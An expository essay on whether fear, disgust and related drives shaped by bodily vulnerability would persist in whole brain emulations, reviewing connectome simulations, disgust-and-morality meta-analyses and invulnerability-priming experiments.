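# Drives shaped by bodily vulnerability and what would become of them in emulated minds

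## What brain emulation would copy and which dangers it would remove

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would reproduce a particular brain's function by copying its structure into software. *Can software suffer?* (2014) quotes a definition by the researcher Anders Sandberg, in which engineers scan one brain in detail and build a software model of its physiology that is so faithful that causes and effects inside it run essentially as they did in the original. The resulting mind, called an emulation, is unedited if nobody deliberately changes its circuits or memories. An unedited emulation remembers the same childhood as the person scanned, likes the same food and shrinks from the same things.

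Disgust, pain, fear and impatience evolved in animals that could catch diseases, suffer injuries from bites and falls, or die before an expected meal arrived. An emulated brain would keep the circuits behind these drives but would no longer face most of those dangers. The drives might then fade, or persist without protecting against anything, and the moral judgments and preferences that depend on them might also change.

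In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) use "simulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by whatever means, and "emulation" for one that produces them through the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write in the diarist's style, but when asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it will probably make up an answer. Such a model might also write fearfully about snakes without containing anything like the circuit that makes a person jump at the sight of one.

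As of late 2026, nobody has emulated the brain of a fly, a mouse or a human. In *A connectomics milestone*, Google researchers Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* (2026) estimates that a whole-brain map of the mouse is another 10 to 15 years away. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to single synapses, the contacts between neurons, is about a cubic millimeter, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) estimates that human brain emulation is a few decades away.

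### The dangers that go and the dangers that arrive

An emulation has no biological tissue, so it would not face infection, injury, starvation or aging unless someone programmed them into a simulated body. Starvation has the closest equivalent, because an emulation that cannot pay for computing might run slowly, run in less detail or stop. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, expect computing, storage and communication to keep costing something for the foreseeable future, and they expect cheaper and more expensive versions of emulation to compete. The economist Robin Hanson's scenario of a society of emulations depends largely on such costs.

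Other dangers have looser parallels in biology, or none. Someone can delete an emulation, and a fire or a failed disk can destroy the hardware it runs on. An intruder can alter its memories or loyalties in ways it may be unable to notice. A thief can copy it and run the copy elsewhere, for any purpose and any length of time, without the original knowing. The neuroscientist Alan Jasanoff, interviewed by the McGovern Institute, grants that an uploaded mind might be free of biological suffering and death, but asks how it could escape their virtual equivalents.

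An emulated mind with backups could survive the loss of a single copy. Suppose, for illustration, that accidents destroy any given copy with a probability *p* of 1% a year. If *n* copies sit in different places and fail independently, the chance of losing all of them in the same year is *pⁿ*, which for three copies is one in a million. But some events could destroy every copy at once, such as the collapse of the company that stores them or the theft of the master password by an attacker. Call the yearly chance of such an event *q*. The total risk is then roughly *q + pⁿ*, and adding copies cannot reduce it below *q*. If *q* is 0.1%, the emulation would still face about the same yearly risk of death as a young adult in a rich country. Since that risk would not rise with age, the emulation would have an even chance of surviving about 700 years.

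Extra copies also make theft more likely. If thieves have a 1% chance of stealing each copy in a year, the chance that they get at least one is about 3% with three copies and nearly 10% with ten. An emulation that feared capture would therefore want fewer copies than one that feared erasure.

If an emulation is backed up every night, the destruction of the running copy erases at most a day of memories, which looks more like a blackout after a concussion than like death. That holds only for someone who counts the restored copy as the same person. Sandberg's list of unsettled problems in the field includes what happens when someone "kills" one version and leaves others running. An emulation that did not believe it would survive as the restored copy would have as much to fear from a disk failure as anyone has from a heart attack. Invulnerability is therefore a matter of degree, and depends partly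 on what the emulation believes about its own survival.

### Four ways danger can shape a drive

Whether a drive would outlast its danger depends on how the danger shaped it in the first place.

Some reactions are fixed responses to certain cues and occur whether or not there is any real danger. A person blinks when a ball flies at their face, even if they are behind a window. An unedited emulation would probably still blink, even if it knew it had backups, as long as the cue reached the circuit that produces the response.

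Copying a fly's wiring has already reproduced part of its escape response, even though nothing could swat the simulated fly. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned the wiring map of one fly's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 simple model neurons and ran it without any training. When they stimulated a group of neurons that detect approaching objects, the giant fiber, a neuron whose spike triggers the fly's escape take-off, fired at about 45 spikes a second. It did not fire at all in a network with the same number of connections but shuffled partners. The model's motor neuron for take-off, however, stayed silent until the researchers added a connection by hand. In a living fly, the giant fiber reaches that motor neuron partly through electrical junctions, which the map does not record.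 An emulation could likewise lose a fixed response through an unintended gap in the scan.

A learned response comes from experience, and new experience can weaken it. Someone bitten by a dog at six may still cross the street to avoid dogs at thirty, and may get over the fear after a few months of living with a friendly one. Because the scan copies the memory of the bite, the emulation starts with the fear at full strength. Losing it takes repeated safe encounters with dogs, so an emulation that uses its new freedom to avoid them altogether may keep the fear for centuries.

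Calibrated responses adjust their strength to signs of danger, either current or from early life. People walking home at night through a strange neighborhood startle at noises they would ignore in their own kitchen. An emulation's jumpiness should settle down if its surroundings are full of signs of safety, but it may not if the designers fill its world with signs of danger, such as dark alleys. By contrast, a woman who went hungry as a child may still keep an overfull pantry at sixty, and her emulation would inherit that early calibration with no second childhood in which to reset it.

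A reasoned response depends on what a person believes about the danger. Drivers who buckle up because they know the accident figures would have no reason to do so in a car that could not crash. Given good evidence that a danger was gone, an emulated person could change such behavior within an hour of waking up. They could also respond to new dangers. A careful person might check the date of their last backup before doing anything risky.

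Most drives combine innate reactions, learned associations and reasoning about danger. A person may avoid old milk because it smells bad, because they remember getting sick from drinking some, and because of the date on the label. An emulation that knew milk could not harm it might stop checking the date but still gag at the smell.

### Snakes and city dwellers

Fear of snakes shows that a drive can outlast its danger in ordinary people. Snakebites kill about 125,000 people a year worldwide, according to *From words to worries* (2026), a study of how parents talk to young children about snakes, but in temperate cities the fear is far more widespread than the threat. *Why Are Some Snakes More Terrifying and What Is Behind the Fear?* (2025) gives 12,290 deaths a year for Africa and a negligible number for Central Europe. The fear is still far from universal. In *Endogenous opioid system modulates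 proximal and distal threat signals* (2025), 786 people rated their fear of snakes from 1 to 10. The average was 5.43, with about a third of the ratings above 7 and another third below 3.

How frightening people find a snake seems to have little to do with how dangerous it is. In *Hooding cobras can get ahead of other snakes* (2024), Somalis and Czechs ranked pictures of snakes by how frightening they were. The researchers often met snakebite survivors in Somaliland, whereas Czechs know cobras only from zoos, media and culture. The two rankings still agreed considerably, and three deadly snakes native to the Somalis' region, including the black mamba, ranked well below the median. This fits a response to certain shapes better than a response to local risk. However, a ranking shows only the order of a person's fears, so the Czechs could have been much less afraid and still produced the same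 order.

If part of the fear of snakes and spiders is innate, it should appear early in life, and there is some evidence that it does. *Itsy Bitsy Spider…* (2017) found that young infants' pupils widened in response to snakes and spiders, which indicates increased arousal. Arousal is not the same as fear, and the study discusses the idea that safe exposure as children grow up may extinguish any fear that evolved. In the psychologist Martin Seligman's older theory, people inherit only a readiness to learn the fear. *Fear inoculation among snake experts* (2021) explains that, under this theory, such a fear forms quickly and then resists extinction. If so, an emulation of someone who had learned the fear before the scan might need to encounter a great many harmless snakes to lose it.

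However, a threat does not have to be ancient to provoke a strong reaction. *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats* (2026) measured changes in skin resistance, a sign of bodily arousal, as people looked at pictures of threats. Venomous snakes and firearms did not differ significantly in how often they set off a change, though this is weak evidence that their effects are equal. Still, if firearms, which are only some centuries old, can arouse the body in the same way as venomous snakes, an emulation could probably come to dread deletion in the same physical way, provided it still had something like skin and a pulse.

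### With and without a simulated body

A brain runs partly on signals from the body, including hormones and input from the gut, heart and immune system. Several of the drives shaped by bodily vulnerability largely signal the body's condition. Linssen and Koene assume that an emulation would act through an avatar, either a simulated body or a robot. A mind could in principle run without a body, connected to the world by text or a camera, but its builders would then have to decide what to supply in place of signals from the stomach and skin. They could supply nothing, but the mind might not experience that as neutral, since many people who lose a limb feel pain where the limb used to be.

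The fly network gives some idea of how much the body contributes. Minnick and colleagues placed it in a simulated fly body, in arenas with 32 odor sources behind walls. The fly reached 95% of the sources, but only 18% with the shuffled wiring. When the researchers replayed the successful fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, it reached 2%, so the commands rarely led it to an odor source without the sensation that had produced them.

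This body had legs and a sense of smell and could detect approaching objects, but Minnick and colleagues connected it to the network with only two fixed rules, one for the senses and one for the legs. Lifelike movement can also be misleading. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a worm to the body of a fly and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The combination exists nowhere in nature, yet it produced highly realistic walking. So an emulation that moved and spoke like its original might still have the wrong chemistry. This is a serious gap for the drives, since Zanichelli and colleagues report that current models still largely leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signaling that changes how whole populations of neurons respond. They also leave open whether a faithful emulation needs hormones, or even the entire body.

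Sickness behavior is one example of what an emulated brain could lose. During an infection, immune cells release signaling proteins (cytokines) that act on the brain, and the patient becomes tired, avoids company, and loses appetite and interest in most things. The usual explanation is that this saves energy for fighting the infection. Researchers can induce a mild version with endotoxin, a fragment of bacterial cell wall that triggers an immune response but contains no live bacteria. In *Cytokine-Associated Emotional and Cognitive Disturbances in Humans*, Reichenberg and colleagues (2001) injected 20 healthy men with 0.8 nanograms of endotoxin per kilogram of body weight in one session and with salt water in another. Endotoxin raised body temperature by about half a degree Celsius. The men reported no more physical symptoms than after the salt water, but their anxiety and low mood increased,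 with moderate effect sizes of 0.55 and 0.66, and their memory got worse. Those with more cytokines in their blood tended to feel lower. The sample was small and all male, and the effect passed within hours, but it is hard to explain the effect by the men noticing that they were ill.

A bodiless emulation would have no cytokines, so presumably it would not become listless the way people do during an infection. An emulation with a simulated immune system could, if its world contained simulated germs. If the builders instead kept the brain's chemical surroundings fixed at their values on the day of the scan, and the person had a fever that day, the emulation might stay listless with no infection to recover from.

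### Losing a danger, a belief or a circuit

There is no emulation to study, so the evidence has to come from people who lack the danger, the belief in it, or a brain circuit that responds to it, and it matters which is missing. Someone who has become immune to a disease without knowing it may still believe they are in danger. A person who has been falsely reassured no longer believes in a danger they still face. Brain damage can destroy a circuit in someone who still faces the danger and can still describe it. An unedited emulation would differ from all of these people, as the table shows.

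| Case | Bodily danger | Belief in the danger | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| City dweller who fears snakes | Nearly absent | Often absent | Intact |
| Vaccinated person who trusts the vaccine | Much lower, for one disease | Much lower | Intact |
| Person who has never felt pain | Higher than usual | Present, from teaching | Pain signal missing since birth |
| Person with damage to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that helps detect threats | Unchanged | Often present | Damaged |
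| Unedited emulation | Gone, with new dangers in its place | Depends on what it knows and trusts | Intact |

The vaccinated person is the closest comparison to an emulation that keeps its fears but no longer faces the dangers behind them, though only for one disease and in a body that can still catch all the others. The two medical conditions are more dramatic and easier to overinterpret. A circuit usually does several jobs, and the amygdala also helps assign value to things that pose no threat, so a patient's unusual choices may come from losing one of those other functions. Deliberately removing a circuit would also face the evolutionary optimality challenge, the question of why evolution has not already made a change if it would be an improvement. These patients are a better guide to an emulation whose designers removed the circuit than to one that keeps its fears.

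## Disgust and the severity of moral judgment

Disgust mainly guards against infection, which would pose almost no danger to an unedited emulation. But disgust is also connected with morality, and people use the same word for rotten meat and corrupt politicians. If feeling disgust makes people condemn others more harshly, an emulation might still judge them more harshly, partly because of a risk of infection it no longer faced. Psychologists have tested whether disgust has this effect for about twenty years, and the effect has mostly shrunk as samples have grown.

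### How disgust guards against infection

The body's immune system fights germs only once they are inside, and fighting them usually strains the body more than avoiding them would. In 2006 the psychologist Mark Schaller proposed that people have a behavioral immune system, a set of psychological mechanisms that detect signs of infection and prompt avoidance. Other animals have similar defenses. According to *The Inclusive Behavioral Immune System*, social lobsters and bullfrog tadpoles avoid members of their own species that carry a lethal pathogen, and mandrills avoid grooming infected companions.

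*Visual Perception of Moisture Is a Pathogen Detection Mechanism* describes human pathogen avoidance as a sequence. The senses pick up a cue, such as a sour smell, a rash or a slimy surface, and the brain evaluates how threatening it is. Disgust follows, often with nausea, and makes the person pull back, spit something out or keep their distance, even if they know nothing about germs.

The cues of infection are unreliable: people can be contagious before they show symptoms, and a harmless birthmark can look like a rash. *Pathogens and Immigrants* explains that the system that responds to these cues should therefore be oversensitive, since ignoring a real infection usually does more harm than avoiding something safe. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people accept alarms over burnt toast so that the detector will go off in a real fire.

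*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) shows that a response that gives complete protection is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger exceeds the burden of responding divided by the harm the danger would do. For infection, this means avoiding something whenever *p × I > A*, where *p* is the probability of infection, *I* is the harm an infection would do and *A* is the burden of avoidance. Suppose a portion of leftover chicken costs $5 to replace, and food poisoning would do $500 worth of harm in lost work and misery. Throwing the chicken away is then worthwhile if the risk is above 1%. If a faint smell indicates a risk of 2%, eating 100 portions would lead to about two illnesses and $1,000 worth of harm. Throwing them all away would cost only $500, even though about 98 of them would have been safe.

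For an emulation, *I* is zero, so avoidance would never be justified under the rule. But people don't calculate this when they smell sour milk. Natural selection set the sensitivity of the response over many generations in which infections could kill, and the scan would copy that sensitivity. As Nesse points out, better information can normally reduce false alarms, but only if it reaches the mechanism that produces them.

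Some of this sensitivity probably changes with experience. *Training Improves Avoidance of Natural Sick Faces* describes a theory in which disease detection continually adjusts as people encounter signs of illness, and cites evidence that the sound of sneezing makes people feel more vulnerable to disease. Disgust would then depend partly on how often people encounter such signs. However, these experiments increased the signs of disease for only a few minutes, so they do not show how far disgust would fall after years without any.

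*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) summarizes a theory by the psychologist Joshua Tybur and colleagues that disgust evolved to keep people away from pathogens and later took on other functions. In this theory, sexual disgust steers people away from partners with whom they would be unlikely to have healthy children, and moral disgust helps groups coordinate punishment of rule-breakers. An emulation would have no use for pathogen disgust and, unless emulations reproduced sexually, little use for sexual disgust. Moral disgust could remain useful, because other minds could still cheat an emulation or steal its copies.

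Researchers disagree about whether moral disgust is really disgust. In everyday English, "disgusted" can also mean angry, so people who say that tax fraud disgusts them may not feel sick.

### Cause, amplifier or source of moral judgment

Landy and Goodwin distinguish three claims about disgust and moral judgment. The elicitation hypothesis holds that judging an act to be immoral causes disgust. The amplification hypothesis holds that disgust makes people judge immoral acts more harshly. The moralization hypothesis holds that disgust alone can make people condemn an act they would otherwise consider morally neutral.

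The strongest evidence is for the claim that moral violations elicit disgust. People who had read about a moral violation were more likely to complete "REVOL_ING" as "revolting" than as "revolving", and people who receive unfair offers in money games make the facial expression typical of disgust. Critics reply that such expressions may be deliberate signals of disapproval. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025) combined 78 studies with 10,617 participants and found that moral violations increased disgust by about half a standard deviation on average, though results varied widely between studies.

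Elicitation matters least for an emulation, though. If disgust only follows from moral judgments, an emulation without disgust would reach the same verdicts. Its morality would depend on disgust only if amplification or moralization were true. To test those, researchers need incidental disgust, which is caused by something unrelated to the act people are judging. Otherwise they cannot tell whether disgust led people to condemn the act or resulted from their condemning it.

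### The founding experiments

Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, used hypnosis to add disgust without changing the act being judged. They told highly hypnotizable people that they would feel a brief pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word, and that they would forget this instruction. The word was "take" for half of the groups and "often" for the others. Participants then read six short stories about wrongdoing, three of which contained their word. In one story, a congressman who campaigns against corruption either "will take bribes" or "is often bribed" by the tobacco lobby. After each story, participants marked on a line how wrong the act was, and the researchers converted the marks to scores from 0 to 100.

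Wheatley and Haidt analyzed only the 45 of 64 participants who had forgotten the instruction. Their average rating was 73.9 when the story contained their word and 64.7 when it did not. The hypnosis seems to have affected their appetite too. When assistants invited everyone to "take" a cookie, people hypnotized to feel disgust at that word took about half as many as the others. But the word didn't change how wrong participants thought it was for a man to eat his dead dog, perhaps because the story was already about as disgusting as it could be.

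In a second experiment, with 63 participants in the analysis, the difference was smaller (73.4 against 69.6) and statistically significant on only one of the two tests that Wheatley and Haidt reported. This experiment also included a story with no wrongdoing, about a student council representative called Dan who picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. The disgust word raised Dan's average wrongness rating from 2.7 to 14.0. One participant explained, "It just seems like he's up to something." This is the most memorable evidence for moralization, but 14 is close to the end of the scale marked "not at all morally wrong", and a minority of suspicious participants could have produced the increase.

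In *Disgust as embodied moral judgment*, Schnall, Haidt and colleagues (2008) used more ordinary sources of disgust than hypnosis. In four experiments, people smelled a novelty "fart spray", spent time in a disgusting room, recalled a disgusting experience or watched a scene from *Trainspotting* in which a drug addict searches a filthy toilet for his drugs. All four methods led to harsher moral judgments, but with every method except the smell, the effect depended on how closely people attended to their own bodily sensations. Landy and Goodwin mention a pilot study by the same team in which people plunged their arms into a gooey substance, with no effect on their judgments. Schnall and colleagues suggested that people discounted their disgust because the substance was so obviously its source.

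The largest early effect came from taste. In 2011 the psychologists Kendall Eskine and Natalie Kacinik and the philosopher Jesse Prinz gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, a sweet fruit punch or water, and had them judge the stories from Wheatley and Haidt's first experiment. They told participants the study was about how arm movements affect thinking. The people who drank the bitter liquid judged the acts much more harshly than those who drank water, by 1.09 standard deviations, a measure called Cohen's *d*. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the bitter group would be harsher than a random person from the water group about 78% of the time. But only 15 people in the analysis had drunk the bitter liquid, and samples that small can easily exaggerate an effect.

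### What happened with more data

Landy and Goodwin gathered 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished, that tested the amplification hypothesis, which holds that disgust makes moral judgments harsher. The average effect size was *d* = 0.11. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen disgusted participant would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen control participant about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The average was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones.

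Results from small experiments vary widely, and if the disappointing ones go unpublished, the published average will be too high. Landy and Goodwin applied a correction called trim and fill, which estimates how many studies are missing from one side of the range and adds them back. It added ten studies to the published ones, and the average fell to −0.01. The correction is uncertain because real differences between small and large studies can produce the same lopsided pattern. But even without it, the effect is so small that an experiment would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

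Landy and Goodwin also argue that 0.11 is best read as an upper limit. The *Trainspotting* clip may provoke disapproval of the addict as well as disgust, and someone seated at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter. That disapproval or annoyance could carry over into the next moral judgment. The average effect on judgments of neutral acts like Dan's was larger, at 0.21, but it came from only 13 studies, and the unpublished ones showed no significant effect.

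Schnall, Haidt and colleagues replied in *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings* that the meta-analysis supported their work and that Landy and Goodwin had drawn the wrong conclusions from it. Landy and Goodwin defended their position in *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate* (2015). In Schnall and colleagues' favor, the uncorrected average effect was positive and statistically significant. Disgusting smells and tastes also had clearly larger effects than pictures, while imagined disgust had almost none. The case for amplification therefore depended heavily on smell and taste, and the largest effect in that group came from the bitter drink.

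Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the drink experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 people (*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, 2020). People rated the bitter drink 5.8 out of 7 for how disgusting it was, against 1.4 for water, but it hardly changed their moral judgments. Eskine and colleagues had found the strongest effect among political conservatives, so Ghelfi and colleagues also compared political groups. The table gives the average wrongness ratings out of 100.

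| Drink | All participants | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter | 70.7 | 71.0 | 69.4 |
| Water | 68.9 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| Sweet | 71.3 | 73.5 | 71.2 |

In every group, people who drank fruit punch judged most harshly. In one of the statistical models, people who had the bitter drink judged slightly more harshly than those who had water, but disgust can hardly explain this if a pleasant drink has at least as large an effect.

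The most recent large meta-analysis, by Salvo and colleagues, is more favorable to amplification. They found an average effect of 0.30 across 61 studies of passing disgust, with no clear sign of publication bias. However, they included only peer-reviewed studies, and unpublished studies had lowered Landy and Goodwin's average. They also counted outcomes such as political attitudes and religiosity alongside moral judgments. Their list of studies includes the original drink experiment but not its replication, although their search ran until October 2021. The 0.30 average is therefore probably too high.

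The results are more informative when divided by the target of the disgust than when averaged. In eight studies where the disgust was not directed at anyone, it had no effect on judgments of other people (−0.03). In 12 studies where it was directed at other people, the effect was 0.68. So disgust may affect these judgments when it is directed at a person, but not when it comes from a bad smell in the room. However, someone who finds a person disgusting may already disapprove of them, and incidental disgust was supposed to avoid that problem.

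*Scents of right and wrong* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) again tested the effect of smells, this time on children as well as adults. In the adult experiment, 36 students in Guangzhou judged the same six acts on three occasions, with an open bottle of strawberry essence, fishy essence or plain water in front of them. Three acts harmed a person or an animal, such as stepping on a kitten's tail. The other three violated purity, which means that people see them as defiling the body or soul, such as drinking urine. Most students reported disgust at the fishy smell, but they did not judge either kind of act significantly more harshly with it than with water. They judged the harmful acts more harshly with the fishy smell than with the strawberry one, so a pleasant smell may have made them more lenient. Among 93 preschoolers, only the four-year-olds judged more harshly with the fishy smell than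 with water, and that group had just 28 children, so the result could easily be due to chance.

These results make a strong version of amplification unlikely, but *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025), a primer on the debate, still treats the question as open. Much of the remaining evidence for a connection comes from differences between people.

### People who are easily disgusted

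People differ in how easily they are disgusted, and psychologists measure this disgust sensitivity with questionnaires about things like finding mold on leftovers. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between disgust sensitivity and moral condemnation. If you picked two people at random, the more easily disgusted one would be the harsher judge about 57% of the time. The effect is still modest, but it is roughly twice as far from chance as Landy and Goodwin's average for passing disgust, and it is based on far more people.

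A stable tendency to feel disgust could affect moral judgment even if a passing feeling of disgust does not. Someone smelling fart spray in a laboratory formed their opinion of bribery years ago, and a few unpleasant minutes are unlikely to change it. Someone who has felt revulsion at certain sexual acts since adolescence has had many occasions to form an opinion under its influence. Their disgust also comes from the act itself, so they can't attribute it to something irrelevant. This would fit Donner and colleagues' finding that the correlation is stronger for sexual disgust.

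A correlation between disgust sensitivity and harsher moral judgment does not show that the first causes the second. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* warns against inferring the effects of a passing emotion from those of a lasting tendency, and the reverse inference is no safer. Landy and Goodwin suggest that the causation could run the other way. People often encounter body odor or dog mess because someone neglected a social duty, so those who are strict about such duties may notice these things more and feel disgust more often. Political conservatism could also explain part of the correlation, since conservatives tend to be more easily disgusted and, under some conditions, more punitive.

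Another possibility is that some people react strongly to everything. Landy and Piazza, in *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust*, asked 202 people how wrong various acts were, including acts that were merely unwise, such as eating junk food or running in the rain. Disgust sensitivity correlated with the condemnation of unwise acts (0.31) about as strongly as with the condemnation of moral violations (0.30). A tendency to react with anger correlated even more strongly with the condemnation of unwise acts (0.41), but hardly at all with the condemnation of moral violations. In further studies, people who were more easily disgusted also rated others as less competent and made more extreme judgments of beauty. If this explanation is right, making an emulation less prone to disgust would have little effect on its moral judgments unless its other emotions became weaker too.

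The connection between disgust and moral judgment may also depend on acts that are both immoral and unhygienic. *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* tested this by including good deeds that involve contact with germs, such as a nurse changing an elderly patient's soiled sheets. People found the nurse's task disgusting but not wrong, and most of the association between immorality and disgust disappeared once immorality was separated from germs. However, *Body Odor Disgust Sensitivity Predicts Moral Harshness Toward Moral Violations of Purity* (Liuzza, Olofsson and colleagues, 2019), a preregistered study of 632 people, found that those who were more disgusted by body odors judged purity violations more harshly.

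Culture probably also plays a part. When Salvo and colleagues combined studies of passing and lasting disgust, the average effect on moral judgment was 0.43 in Western countries and close to zero in studies from China, Singapore and Taiwan. A response fixed in every human brain should not vary that much, so people may learn to connect disgust with morality even if disgust itself is innate. An emulation would then inherit whatever connection the scanned person had learned.

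### Purity judgments without infection

Knowing that a feeling of disgust has no good cause may not stop it from affecting moral judgments. One of Wheatley and Haidt's participants did remember the hypnotist's instruction, but reported that the word was still disgusting, that it affected the ratings, and that they would then "make up a reason to be disgusted." An emulation could react the same way to a smell it knew was harmless. But if passing disgust has as little influence as the larger studies indicate, the effect on the emulation's moral judgments would be slight.

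An emulation's beliefs about harm should affect its moral judgments much more than disgust does. In *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, people judged someone who went to a crowded festival while sick, and the researchers separately varied how harmful and how disgusting this seemed. Harm accounted for 34% of the variation in how far people saw the behavior as a moral matter, and disgust for 0.2%. An emulation would therefore have little reason to condemn another emulation for coughing in a virtual café, and would probably stop soon after it accepted that nobody there could catch anything. It should still object to someone coughing on a biological person. It might also come to condemn emulations that carelessly spread malicious software, though this may never feel disgusting because code has no smell.

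Some purity rules never depended on harm, so the end of infection would not remove people's reason for holding them. People object when a man eats his dead dog or when second cousins have sex, even if nobody falls ill. An unedited emulation would start with these judgments intact and could hold them long after its disgust had faded, even if disgust had helped to form them in childhood. Arguments, or living among people who disagree, are more likely to weaken them than the loss of disgust.

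Disgust might fade more slowly in an emulation than in a living person. *Age and moral disgust* cites evidence that people become less prone to disgust as they grow older. If aging tissue causes the decline, a person scanned at thirty might still be as easily disgusted a century later. If the cause is long experience with diapers, sickbeds and spoiled food, an emulation's disgust would fade only with similar experiences, which a spotless virtual world would not provide.

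Deliberately reducing disgust would probably have a limited effect too. Lowering an average emulation's disgust sensitivity by one standard deviation would make it less easily disgusted than about 84% of people. Even if disgust sensitivity causes all of the correlation that Donner and colleagues found, this change would reduce the emulation's moral condemnation by only 0.23 standard deviations, and it would still judge more harshly than about 41% of people.

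## Vaccination, epidemics and imagined invulnerability

Soon after waking, an unedited emulation would learn that it could no longer catch a disease or break a leg. Its disgust and fear would be the same as before, but its beliefs about danger would change. In a few small experiments that come close to this situation, people imagined being invulnerable or read that a vaccine protected them, then answered questions about strangers or politics. Other studies have compared countries with more and less disease, or followed people through the COVID-19 pandemic.

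### Imagining a body that cannot be injured

Huang, Ackerman and Bargh (2013), in *Superman to the rescue*, started from the idea that social rejection used to be physically dangerous, since an outcast had to face predators and hunger alone. People today respond to rejection by seeking out people they know and disparaging strangers and people they dislike. If these reactions evolved as protection against physical danger, people who feel safe should show less of both. In the first of three studies, imagining being physically invulnerable reduced the negative attitudes toward stigmatized groups that exclusion otherwise provoked. In the other two, it reduced rejected people's desire for company. An emulation that felt safe might therefore be less hostile to outsiders, but also less interested in its friends.

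The first study also found that believing one could not be injured accounted for the effect, but believing one could not feel pain did not. This distinction matters for an emulation with a simulated body, which might still feel a burn that did it no damage. However, rejection could still be dangerous for an emulation, because the emulation would depend on other people to keep its hardware running.

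Napier, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Superheroes for change*, used a similar exercise to study politics, asking participants to imagine that a genie had given them a superpower. Hot Air's *Simple thought experiment temporarily turned conservatives liberals* (2017) describes the invulnerable version, in which bullets bounce off, fire cannot scorch the skin and a fall from a cliff doesn't hurt. The control group imagined they could fly, which is also exciting but offers much less protection.

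Pacific Standard's *How Fear of a Physical Threat Can Foster Social Conservatism* describes both experiments. In the first, 145 participants from a university's online pool, two-thirds of them women, imagined being either invulnerable or able to fly. They wrote a few sentences about how the power made them feel, named their party, and rated how conservative they were on social and economic issues. Republicans who had imagined invulnerability rated themselves as less socially conservative than those who had imagined flying, and the gap between Republicans and Democrats on social issues shrank by more than half. Economic views did not change. In the second experiment, with 128 people, imagining invulnerability made conservatives less resistant to social change but had no reliable effect on their acceptance of inequality. Liberals' attitudes stayed the same in both experiments.

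These experiments come closest to the emulation question, but they are weak evidence. If a third of the participants in the first experiment were Republicans, about 24 Republicans read each version of the story. A comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least 0.8 standard deviations, which would be large for a few minutes of imagining. Participants also stated their politics after the exercise. If imagining invulnerability makes people describe themselves as less conservative, as the first experiment indicates, it could also have changed who counted as a conservative in the second, making the conservatives in the two groups no longer comparable.

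No independent team appears to have published a replication of the political experiments. The effect of the bitter drink on moral judgment also came from a small study, and it nearly disappeared with more participants.

Virtual reality may produce a stronger feeling of safety than a written story. In *Embodying the avatar of an omnipotent agent modulates the perception of one's own abilities*, volunteers wore a headset and looked out from the body of the Christian God, a muscular man or an ordinary man. Having God's body made them feel more invulnerable. An emulation would probably act through an avatar too, so its designers could affect how safe it felt by choosing its body. But feeling invulnerable is only the first step in Napier and colleagues' argument, and the avatar result doesn't show that political attitudes would change as a result.

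### Vaccines and hand wipes

Vaccination offers real protection, but only against one disease. The behavioral immune system, which steers people away from signs of infection, may also make them wary of harmless strangers. Millar, Fink-Armold and Lovitt (2020) found some evidence for this in *Disease Salience Effects on Desire for Affiliation With In-Group and Out-Group Members*. White Americans who had just encountered a disease threat were less willing to associate with a person of another race shown in a photograph. Disgust and beliefs about how likely the person was to carry an infection appeared to explain the effect.

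If fear of disease increases prejudice, protection from disease should reduce it. Huang, Ackerman and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Immunizing against Prejudice* with three studies, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *A Vaccination Against Social Prejudice*. In the first, 135 people, some already vaccinated against flu, answered questions about immigrants, half of them after reading a warning about flu. Vaccinated people were less prejudiced than unvaccinated people among those who read the warning, but there was no significant difference among those who did not.

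So protection seemed to matter only when people were thinking about the disease. An emulation that never thought about infection might be no less prejudiced than the person was before the scan. The study also did not randomly assign people to be vaccinated, and those who get a flu shot may differ from those who don't in education, trust in doctors or politics, although it is not obvious why such differences would matter only after a warning.

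The second study dealt with this problem by recruiting 26 people who had all been vaccinated. Some read that the vaccine was effective, while others read only how it works. Among those told it was effective, the usual link between aversion to germs and prejudice against groups such as obese people and crack addicts disappeared. Everyone had the same physical protection, so the difference, if real, must have come from what they believed about it. By the same reasoning, an emulation's attitudes might change only once it had been told it was safe and believed it.

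The third study involved 26 undergraduates, half of whom cleaned their hands and keyboard with an antibacterial wipe. Germ-averse students were more negative about outsiders only if they had not used a wipe. But with about 13 students in each group, the correlation between germ aversion and prejudice would have to be around 0.7 in one group and zero in the other for the difference to be statistically significant. A true effect of ordinary size would usually go undetected.

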